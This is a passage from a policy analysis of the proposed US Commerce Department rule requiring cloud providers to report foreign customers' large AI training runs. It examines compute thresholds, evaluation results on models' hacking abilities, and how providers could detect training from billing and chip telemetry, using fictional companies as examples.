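It would be a violation to fail to report, make a false or misleading statement, or keep supplying a reseller that should be suspended. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Prairie could have faced a penalty of up to $240 million if it had not reported its $120 million contract. For a violation involving a hacker's $50 server, the maximum would be the inflation-adjusted $250,000. Commerce took this formula from IEEPA and did not design it for AI, but it would make the training reports by far the larger financial risk per transaction.

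Before imposing a civil penalty, Commerce would have to explain the alleged violation in writing. The company would have 30 days to contest it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have another 30 to make a final decision.

Wilful violations would be crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison. A separate federal law against false statements to the government carries up to five years in prison. Commerce expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties instead. Prairie's compliance officer would therefore probably not be prosecuted for believing Fjordtale's answers about past incidents, but could be prosecuted for certifying them while knowing about the stolen weights.

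## Does a computing threshold pick out models useful for cyberattacks?

President Biden's 2023 order included a temporary test for which models had to be reported, based entirely on how much computation their training used and how fast the cluster was. Judging by evidence from 2025 and 2026, such a test would probably catch the first models to reach a new level of hacking ability, but it would miss many models trained with less computation that reach the same level a few months later.

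### The interim test

Until Commerce set its own conditions, section 4.2(c)(iii) of the White House order applied two. Training the model had to require more than 10²⁶ operations and take place on a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second. Two machines also counted as connected if each had a fast enough link to a third.

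Neither condition is related to hacking. A model that could only forecast the weather would count as potentially useful for cyberattacks if it met both conditions, and a model built to break into computers would not count if it missed either one.

For developers, the order applied the same two figures separately. A company had to report a model trained with enough total operations, and a cluster that was fast enough. For cloud providers, the order joined the figures with "and", so they would not have to report a very large training run on a slower cluster.

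### How many chips and how many days?

A cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second needs at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40 per cent of top speed, the same run takes about 29 days.

Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI training chip when Biden signed the order. Its top speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia's specifications, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to meet the speed condition. A cluster of 20,000 would have only a fifth of the required speed, but running at 40 per cent of its top speed, it would still pass 10²⁶ operations after about 146 days. Training the same model would take five times as long as on the larger cluster, but the provider would not have to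 report it.

Fjordtale, the fictional Norwegian company that rented 60,000 chips for forty days, could avoid a report with a much shorter delay. Renting 40,000 of the same chips for sixty days would use the same number of chip-hours but lower the cluster's top speed from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 8 × 10¹⁹. Fjordtale could also avoid a report by splitting the 60,000 chips equally between two data centres, although training across two sites is harder.

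These escapes depend on how Commerce would have measured a shared cluster. The order refers to the cluster's speed and does not mention the customer's share of it. A customer who rents 20,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000 connected chips arguably trains on a cluster fast enough to meet the threshold. The same training run could be reportable in a large data centre but not in a small one. This ambiguity matters especially for cloud providers, whose customers often share a site.

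The order also counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so how many chips are needed depends on the precision used.

| Chip and number format | Top speed per chip (operations per second) | Chips needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 51,000 |
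| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 25,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 44,000 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 22,000 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 11,000 |

Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip some calculations involving zeros. Nvidia's highest figures include the skipped calculations, but developers rarely use the feature in training. The order refers to maximum capacity "for training AI", which is a reason to ignore those figures. That wording does not settle whether to use the 16-bit or the 8-bit speed, since developers train in both formats. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would meet the test only at the 8-bit speed.

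The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip. A cluster of 20,000 B200s would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 64 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of top speed. Its top speed would still be too low to meet the speed condition, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

### Commerce's wider definition

In its 2024 proposal, Commerce defined a reportable model in general terms instead of adopting the interim test. It left the figures to later interpretive rules, which it had not issued when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Agencies can normally issue interpretive rules without first asking for public comment, so Commerce could have changed the figures with little warning. The software association BSA complained that providers would have no predictable benchmark.

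Under the proposed definition, a model must have either "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern", which Commerce did not explain. It must also have capabilities that could help with or automate some aspect of malicious cyber-enabled activity.

The first part borrows a term from the developers' side of Biden's order, where the examples of dangerous tasks include making biological weapons and evading human control. Neither involves breaking into computers. A model that could help design a pathogen might therefore meet the first part of a definition that was supposed to be about cyberattacks. It would still need some cyber capability to meet the second part, but Commerce made that easy. Its list of examples covers:

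- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information;
- finding vulnerabilities in software;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or network;
- data poisoning, which corrupts the data that an AI model learns from;
- choosing and ranking targets;
- generating or spreading disinformation or misinformation;
- controlling cyber operations remotely.

Disinformation does not fit Commerce's own definition of malicious cyber-enabled activities. Like the definition in the 2021 order, it covers only attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them. Someone who publishes a false story on their own website does not compromise a computer. A false message can be part of an attack, for example when an email pretending to be from the IT department persuades an employee to reveal a password, but the term "social engineering" already covers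 that. Misinformation fits even less well, because the word usually includes honest mistakes.

Almost any general-purpose language model can write a persuasive email or a false news story, so the list would exclude very few. Commerce added that a model would count if it met the technical conditions in the interpretive rules. Whatever figures Commerce chose for those conditions would therefore have mattered much more than the list.

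Commerce also asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a customer was training a reportable model. It had defined a red flag as a sign of possible malicious cyber-enabled activity. That definition suited the hacking rules, but lawful training gives no such sign, so the term needed a different definition for AI training.

BSA asked Commerce to replace all this with a defined amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. It conceded that a threshold would be too broad, because providers cannot tell why a customer needs so much computing power, and too narrow, because it would miss powerful smaller models. BSA still considered a number more objective than Commerce's definition and better at identifying the most capable models. It mentioned only the total number of operations, not the speed of the cluster, so under its test a run of more than 10²⁶ operations on 20,000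 H100s would be reportable.

### How many models exceed 10²⁶ operations?

Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was well above the computing used to train the models of its day. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. The first model in Epoch's data to exceed the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that its training took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

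The computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest training runs go from a fifth of a fixed threshold to five times that threshold in two years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030.

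The projection covers only models that Epoch considers notable, for example because they are widely used or highly cited. It also counts all versions built on one original training run as a single model. If Commerce had treated each version separately, it could have received many more reports.

The projection is hard to check because developers increasingly keep secret how much computing they use for training. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had used at least 10²⁵ operations, but estimated that only Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had used more than 10²⁶. A later Epoch dataset has a speculative figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, but none for Claude Opus 4 or for leading 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

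When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's training computation from its test scores. Epoch checked this method on models with known figures and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers know how much computation they used. Anthropic, for example, told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. A cloud provider would know more than Epoch but less than the developer, since it knows the hardware but not necessarily what the customer does with it.

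### Does more computation mean more capable models?

Epoch's figures allow a rough comparison of computation with general ability. The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Eight points on this index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
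| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66% | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 148 |

Grok 4 is the only model in the table above the threshold, yet the four later models all have similar scores, with overlapping margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within about a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computation. It scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4, which used five times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3.2.

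The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and DeepSeek had five more months than xAI to improve its methods, so the table does not show that computation is unimportant. With the same methods and data, a developer would still expect a larger training run to produce a better model. But by 2025 the differences between developers were big enough that a single computing threshold could not reliably separate the more capable models from the rest.

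The threshold can also cover models that are irrelevant to hacking. Epoch thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo, which generate video, probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A video generator trained with ten times as many operations could meet the interim test even if it could not write code.

### Does it mean better hackers?

The best evidence for the threshold is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic decided against a general release because of a "large increase in capabilities", and gave the model to selected partners for defensive security work. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

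AISI also gave models access to a simulated corporate network and told them to take it over. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results do not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

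Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months. Most of the tests measured how well models exploit known flaws. It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding new flaws, because Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on looking for them.

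Anthropic has not said how many operations it used to train the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of around 10²⁷ from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who based it on the company's total computing supply. If Greenblatt is right, the model used about ten times the 10²⁶ threshold, and the threshold would have picked out the model with the most worrying jump in hacking ability. The same article says that 10²⁷ is roughly what the long-term trend in computation would predict. In that case, computation alone may not explain why the model was so far ahead of the trend in hacking.

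Epoch's comparison of two versions of Mythos Preview supports this doubt. An early internal version was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April was much better. Both versions would probably have been on the same side of the threshold, whatever Anthropic did in between.

#### Cheaper models catch up

The evidence against the threshold comes mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with leading closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

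GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated corporate network, where it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse. AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Epoch has no computation estimates for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, but it does for their predecessors, both released in December 2025. It estimates that Z.ai used about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train V3.2. Each company would have needed to increase its computation more than twentyfold in about half a year to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. The two newer models were therefore probably below it, even though they could match the best hacking models of the previous winter on short tasks.

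The largest models may still have an advantage. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. That gap is slightly larger than AISI's estimate for the short tasks, though the two organisations used different tests.

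An investigator looking for models that could help attackers would need to know about GLM-5.2 as well as Mythos Preview. Attackers do not need the best model, and AISI notes that the developer of a downloadable model cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. A report triggered by 10²⁶ operations would give the government at most a few months' notice of new abilities before they spread to models below the threshold.

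#### Fine-tuning and time to think

Developers can add abilities to a model after its main training run with very little computation. One way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The smaller model benefits from the computation used to train the stronger one, but that computation does not count toward the smaller model's total.

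Biden's order does not make clear whether the total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training. Suppose a foreign customer downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends an afternoon fine-tuning it to find software flaws. The finished model required more than 10²⁶ operations, but the customer performed hardly any of them. If the original operations count, thousands of small, harmless jobs could meet the first half of the test. If they do not, the customer could turn a large model into a hacking tool while staying far below the threshold. Commerce's definition of a training run covered any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, so its interpretive rules would have had to settle this.

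A model can also do better if it has more time to work on a problem. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress on the simulated network up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected it to improve further with a higher limit. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 100 million tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-millionth of the threshold. AISI estimated that an attempt of this length would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a model is not training, so no training threshold could cover these attempts.

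Small models may be useful to attackers too. Epoch cites the security start-up AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program or writing code to exploit it, so this is weaker evidence than AISI's tests. But an attacker could cheaply search a lot of code by running a small model many times in parallel.

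### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of computing thresholds do not generally treat them as a measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Training computation is correlated with a model's abilities, regulators can count it early in development, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they wanted tests and risk assessments to help decide what safeguards are appropriate.

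Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker preferred thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord warned that thresholds would lose much of their value if developers came to rely on using more computation when a model runs.

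The cyber results of 2026 support both critics. GLM-5.2 had dangerous abilities even though it was probably trained with a fraction of 10²⁶ operations, and Mythos Preview improved when AISI let it run for longer. Epoch concluded in 2025 that regulators would have to either handle a rapidly growing number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising the threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would exempt even more models that can hack. Lowering it to 4 × 10²⁴ would catch models like DeepSeek-V3.2, but also many older and weaker ones, such as GPT-4.

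Heim and Koessler's defence still holds for a government that mainly wants early warning about the most capable models. A threshold is easy to apply, and a harmless model that crosses it only creates some paperwork for the provider. But they assume that somebody then examines the model. Developers whose models crossed the threshold had to hand over their test results, but the cloud providers' reports would contain none. Commerce would learn that a foreign customer was training a very large model, but it would need another source to find out whether the model was good at hacking.

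## Can a cloud provider tell that a customer is training a large model?

A cloud provider knows how much hardware each customer rents. It can often collect enough data to judge whether the customer is using that hardware to train a model, but it usually cannot see the model itself.

### Identity, hardware and activity

A provider learns who its customer is from an identity check, but the record looks the same whether the customer wants to host a website or train a model. To recognise a reportable training run, the provider also has to know how much hardware the customer uses and for what.

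For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed six providers, large and small, to learn which of these facts providers already collect.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
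| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, to maintain the service | Whether machines are working together, and on what kind of job | Only by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | The kind of job, in more detail | As above |
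| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer is building | Not applicable |

Identity checks cover the information that customers can fake most easily. Billing records are much more reliable, because a customer who wants 10,000 chips for a month has to order and pay for them.

Cloud providers do not collect customers' code and data, partly because they have promised not to. According to Heim and colleagues, providers access customer data only with permission, to keep their systems working, or when the law requires it. Customers can also encrypt what they store and send. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, offer a trusted execution environment, which can hide code and data from the machine's owner even while the chip is processing them. Encryption does not hide the number of chips, the hours of use or the electricity they consume.

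Bare-metal rental, in which one customer gets a whole physical machine, makes it harder for the provider to see what the chips are doing. On a virtual server, the provider's software runs beneath the customer's operating system and may be able to record how busy the chips are. A bare-metal customer usually controls all the software on the machine, but the provider can still measure how much power the machine uses and how much data passes through the network switches.

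### What can a bill rule out?

A bill lists the chips a customer rented and the hours of use. From these, the provider can estimate how much computation the customer did:

operations ≈ chips × hours × 3,600 × top speed per chip × utilisation.

At 100 per cent utilisation, with every chip at top speed throughout, the result is an upper bound.

Suppose three customers each rent H100s for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, and providers must report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. For simplicity, this example leaves out the separate condition on cluster speed in Biden's interim test.

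| Chips rented | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16-bit, full speed | 8-bit, full speed | Could the customer have passed 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 30,000 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | Perhaps |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | Yes |

The customer with 5,000 chips could not have reached the threshold even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the provider doesn't need to check further. Nearly all customers rent far less than this, and the provider can clear them using its billing data. Heim and colleagues expected only a small number of any provider's customers to have enough computing power to train a leading model.

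Whether a customer using 30,000 chips reaches 10²⁶ operations depends on utilisation and number format, neither of which appears on the bill, so estimates can differ considerably. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the chip's 16-bit speed and the same utilisation, 60,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

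A provider can infer from a low bill that a customer isn't training a large model on its machines, but the customer may also be renting from a competitor. The bill could also be low if the customer were fine-tuning an existing model, which would still count as large if the total included the computing used in its original training.

Large training runs are harder to rule out when the customer is a foreign reseller. An American provider can calculate how much computation a reseller bought in total, but only the reseller knows whether one of its customers used nearly all of it or hundreds shared it.

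A provider cannot tell from a high bill alone that a customer trained a model, because running a finished model can cost just as much. The customer with 100,000 chips may have spent all 90 days using a finished model to answer questions from the public. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 300 billion parameters could process about 170 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ operations.

### Signs of training

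To tell these two companies apart, the provider has to look at how the chips behave. During a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange their corrections. Traffic between the machines is heavy and regular, very little traffic goes to the internet, and the chips stay about equally busy day and night. A chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers over the internet, and it usually has more work when its users are awake.

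The provider can also get evidence from the network layout. Training one model on tens of thousands of chips requires fast links between them, whereas a company serving users can spread many copies of its model over separate groups of machines. The provider installed the network, so it knows which machines have fast links.

None of these signs is conclusive. A weather simulation also needs closely linked machines and may run steadily for weeks. A company that uses a trained model to summarise an archive of documents has no daily peak in demand and may send little data over the internet until the job is done.

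Heim and colleagues warned that new algorithms and hardware would change the signs of training, so providers would have to keep updating their methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so the chips spend part of the training run doing the same work as when they serve users.

### When does a provider know?

Because the knowledge standard includes awareness of a high probability, a provider might have to report a training run without having seen any code.

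Prairie Cloud, the fictional provider, knew about Fjordtale's plans because Fjordtale's engineers had sent it the model's specifications. Even without the specifications, Prairie would have known that a translation software company had rented 60,000 linked chips for forty days. Training is the obvious explanation, so an official could reasonably conclude that Prairie was aware of a high probability of it. If a national weather service had signed the same contract, Prairie would have had good reason to expect a simulation instead.

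Wilful avoidance of facts also counts as knowledge, which might worry a provider that encrypts its customers' data. If it encrypts everyone's data for security, it can argue convincingly that it isn't trying to avoid learning about AI training. The argument would be weaker if the provider also ignored signs of training in the billing and network records it already had.

Section 7.304 of the Commerce proposal would require each provider to describe the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it used to detect a training run that could produce a reportable model, on the same form as its tools for detecting malicious cyber activity. The proposal does not explicitly require a provider to have a training detector or specify how accurate one should be. However, Commerce could assess a provider's compliance, request an audit and recommend measures to reduce the risk of foreign customers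 training reportable models. A provider that reported having no tools for detecting training runs would probably have to explain why.

These provisions give providers mixed incentives to detect training runs. A provider with a good detector would have to report more runs than a provider without one, and would face heavy penalties if it failed to report them. Only the possibility of an audit would push a reluctant provider towards better detection.

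#### Red flags

Commerce considered using red flags as the basis for presuming that a customer is training a model. This could make a provider's job easier, because the provider would no longer have to weigh the probability in each case. But the proposal's examples of red flags come from the hacking rules. They include suspicious identity details, unusual account activity and warnings from victims or the police. An AI company that has genuine documents and pays its bills on time would raise none of these.

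A better red flag for training would be an order for tens of thousands of linked chips for several weeks. Such an order is legitimate, and the customer might be planning to run a simulation or a chatbot. Commerce would therefore have needed to let providers use other evidence to rebut the presumption that the customer was training a model, or accept many reports about customers who were not training anything.

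### Twenty minutes per report

Commerce estimated that reporting an AI training run would take a provider 20 minutes on average, the same time it allowed for identifying and verifying an ordinary customer and keeping the records. It estimated the whole rule's annualised cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million.

The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. It assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, which also counted every American telecommunications reseller, even though Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

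Commerce divided the cost into seven categories, including learning about the rule, setting up a Customer Identification Program and processing reports. None covers building or running a tool to detect training. Commerce estimated that processing all reports from resellers and about AI training would take each affected company between a day and a week of a manager's time per year, plus half a week to a week of a lawyer's.

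The estimate thus assumes that the provider already knows about the training run and has the details ready. Twenty minutes might be enough to copy them into a form. In the example of Prairie Cloud, the provider needed a week just to get the customer's answers to a questionnaire, even though it had known about the training from the start.

Commerce expected its own work to take longer. It estimated that two officials would each spend ten hours reviewing each notification, but it didn't say how many of the 500 expected notifications would concern AI. The estimate also contains an error, because its total of $409,200 would pay for only eight hours per notification.

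### What the industry said it could not see

Eleven trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, called the AI reporting rule "not practically implementable" in a joint letter that CCIA published in April 2024. They said providers know no more about customers' training practices than about their security practices.

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* makes the same objection in more detail. The council, whose members include cloud providers, said that providers generally cannot see what their customers are running, for privacy and security reasons. It argued that customers would not store sensitive data in the cloud if providers could look at it, and considered them extremely unlikely to hand over confidential details of their models for a government report.

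BSA added that contracts and some local laws restrict providers' access to customer data. It also said a provider would not normally know whether a model could help with social engineering or misinformation, two of the capabilities in Commerce's definition.

These objections are convincing about the model itself. A provider cannot tell from bills or power meters whether a model can write a deceptive email, and it cannot report a theft of model weights that its customer has kept secret. The objections are much less convincing about hardware. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which also opposed the rule, conceded that providers can see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. It said any technical test for a reportable model would have to rely on those two facts.

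According to the joint letter, many of the associations' members already use "behavior-based risk analysis" and look for suspicious activity to stop abuse of their services. Detecting training is a different task from detecting an attack, but a provider that already monitors its customers' behaviour cannot plausibly claim to have no information about what they do.

The size of a reportable run also helps the provider identify it. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $150 million at Fjordtale's price of about $2.08 per chip-hour. Customers don't place orders that large through an automated sign-up page with a credit card. The provider has to reserve machines and negotiate a contract, and its staff can ask what the customer wants them for.

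A hacker who needs one cheap server can hide among millions of other customers, because the provider cannot interview them all. Few customers could train a reportable model, and Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could check these more thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk clients. However, the US-China Business Council warned that malicious customers can supply convincing information about their intended use. To catch a lie, the provider would need a way to compare what the customer said with what the machines are doing.

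### Can software recognise training?

Research from before and after the proposal suggests that BSA was too pessimistic about whether providers can tell one use of large amounts of computing power from another. However, no one has tested the methods on a training run anywhere near 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and colleagues cited earlier work in which a program learned to distinguish between ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

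Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a larger experiment on distinguishing training from other work. They did 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model), and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Every second, they recorded nine readings that the chips provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings do not reveal the customer's code or data, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the job.

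A program that learned from these recordings could tell training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and was nearly as accurate with only five seconds of data. When tested on a different type of data centre chip from the one it had learned from, it was consistently more than 90 per cent accurate.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and taking 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models that were new to it, their program distinguished between training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy.

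Their results also help explain why training is recognisable. Each training step ends with a parameter update, which inference does not include. The update mainly moves data in and out of memory, so it causes a brief, distinctive drop in power use.

A customer's software cannot tamper with an outside probe's readings, so such probes could be useful for bare-metal rentals, where the customer may control the software that reports the chip's own measurements. Unlike a regulator, a cloud provider would not need permission to install the probes, because it owns the machines, but it would have to pay to install and maintain them.

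#### From one chip to a data centre

Neither experiment came close to the scale of a reportable training run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight at a time. A very large run may be easier to recognise, because its chips exchange data in regular patterns that neither experiment needed to measure. But a commercial data centre may make recognition harder, because it has a much greater variety of customers and software than a laboratory.

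False alarms would be a serious problem if a provider checked every customer. Rahman and Tajdari report that their program mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs, none of which were training, would get about 300 false alarms. If it first used billing records to narrow the search to 20 customers with enough chips, none of whom were training, it should expect fewer than one false alarm.

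The order of these checks also matters for the knowledge standard. If a provider ran the program on every job, most of its alarms about large training runs could be wrong, so a single alarm would hardly show that a reportable run was highly probable. An alarm about a customer with 60,000 linked chips would be much stronger evidence.

Power readings for a whole facility can be misleading too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests detection methods on simulated five-minute recordings. The researchers chose five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, and the methods classified all five as training. One was an AI service that received requests at regular intervals. A provider should therefore not rely on power readings alone, although the test does not show how often such patterns occur in real data centres.

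#### Customers who hide their training

A customer may try to disguise training as other work to avoid being reported. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether their program could recognise each of 20 families of disguise without having seen it before. Its accuracy averaged about 92 per cent but fell to 43 per cent for the most effective disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their program on each of four methods of disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the methods and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the result for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

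Disguising training also makes it more expensive. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. To make up for this, a customer would have to rent about 1.4 times as many chip-hours at the low end of that range and more than three times as many at the high end. The provider might not recognise the training, but it would see that the customer's bill was much larger.

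Customers can also split their work between accounts or providers, so that no single bill looks large enough to suggest a large training run. Rahman and Tajdari note that finding such runs depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. The providers, or the government, would then have to combine what each provider found. Commerce encouraged providers to form a consortium to share and analyse data on malicious cyber activity, but it proposed nothing similar for AI training.

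## Whose training would be reported, and whose would not?

Providers would have to report only some of the large training runs on their machines, even if they could recognise all of them. The duty covers transactions by, for or on behalf of foreign persons, because the emergency behind it concerns threats from abroad. A Canadian hospital and a Russian intelligence agency are both foreign persons, and Commerce did not ask providers to treat them differently. Whether a training run must be reported depends partly on the customer's legal status and on which company rents out the machines.

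### Who counts as foreign?

Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, and Commerce proposed no minimum length of stay. A Chinese engineer who rents a cluster while in Palo Alto is therefore not a foreign customer, but becomes one after moving back to Shanghai.

A company organised under American law is a US person, and so are its foreign branches, which are legally part of it. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law. If an American AI laboratory rented servers through a London branch, the provider would have nothing to report. If the laboratory rented them through a British subsidiary instead, the subsidiary would be a foreign customer, even if the same staff trained the same model.

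A foreign developer can also set up an American company, so Commerce told providers to check the customer's beneficial owners. An account falls outside the rules only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If Fjordtale, the fictional Norwegian company, rented chips through a Delaware subsidiary, its founder's 40 per cent stake would keep the account within the rules.

This test works less well for a company with many small shareholders. Beneficial owners are individuals, so a foreign parent company does not count as one. A listed Chinese company could own all of a Delaware subsidiary without any individual holding 25 per cent of it. The provider would then have to ask who exercised "substantial control", a phrase that Commerce did not define but invited the public to comment on. If the only such person were a manager living in California, the account might fall outside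 the rules. The reporting section suggests the opposite, because it covers transactions on behalf of a foreign person, which seems to include a subsidiary's training of a model for its parent. Commerce did not explain which provision would prevail.

American start-ups could face a similar uncertainty. Suppose a Texas company has a Canadian co-founder who lives in Toronto and owns 30 per cent of it. The co-founder is a foreign beneficial owner, so the identity rules apply to the account. The company is training a model for itself, which suggests that the provider need not report the training. But the proposed report would have to include the name of the foreign customer "or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", so Commerce may have expected some reports about American companies.

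#### Which providers have to report?

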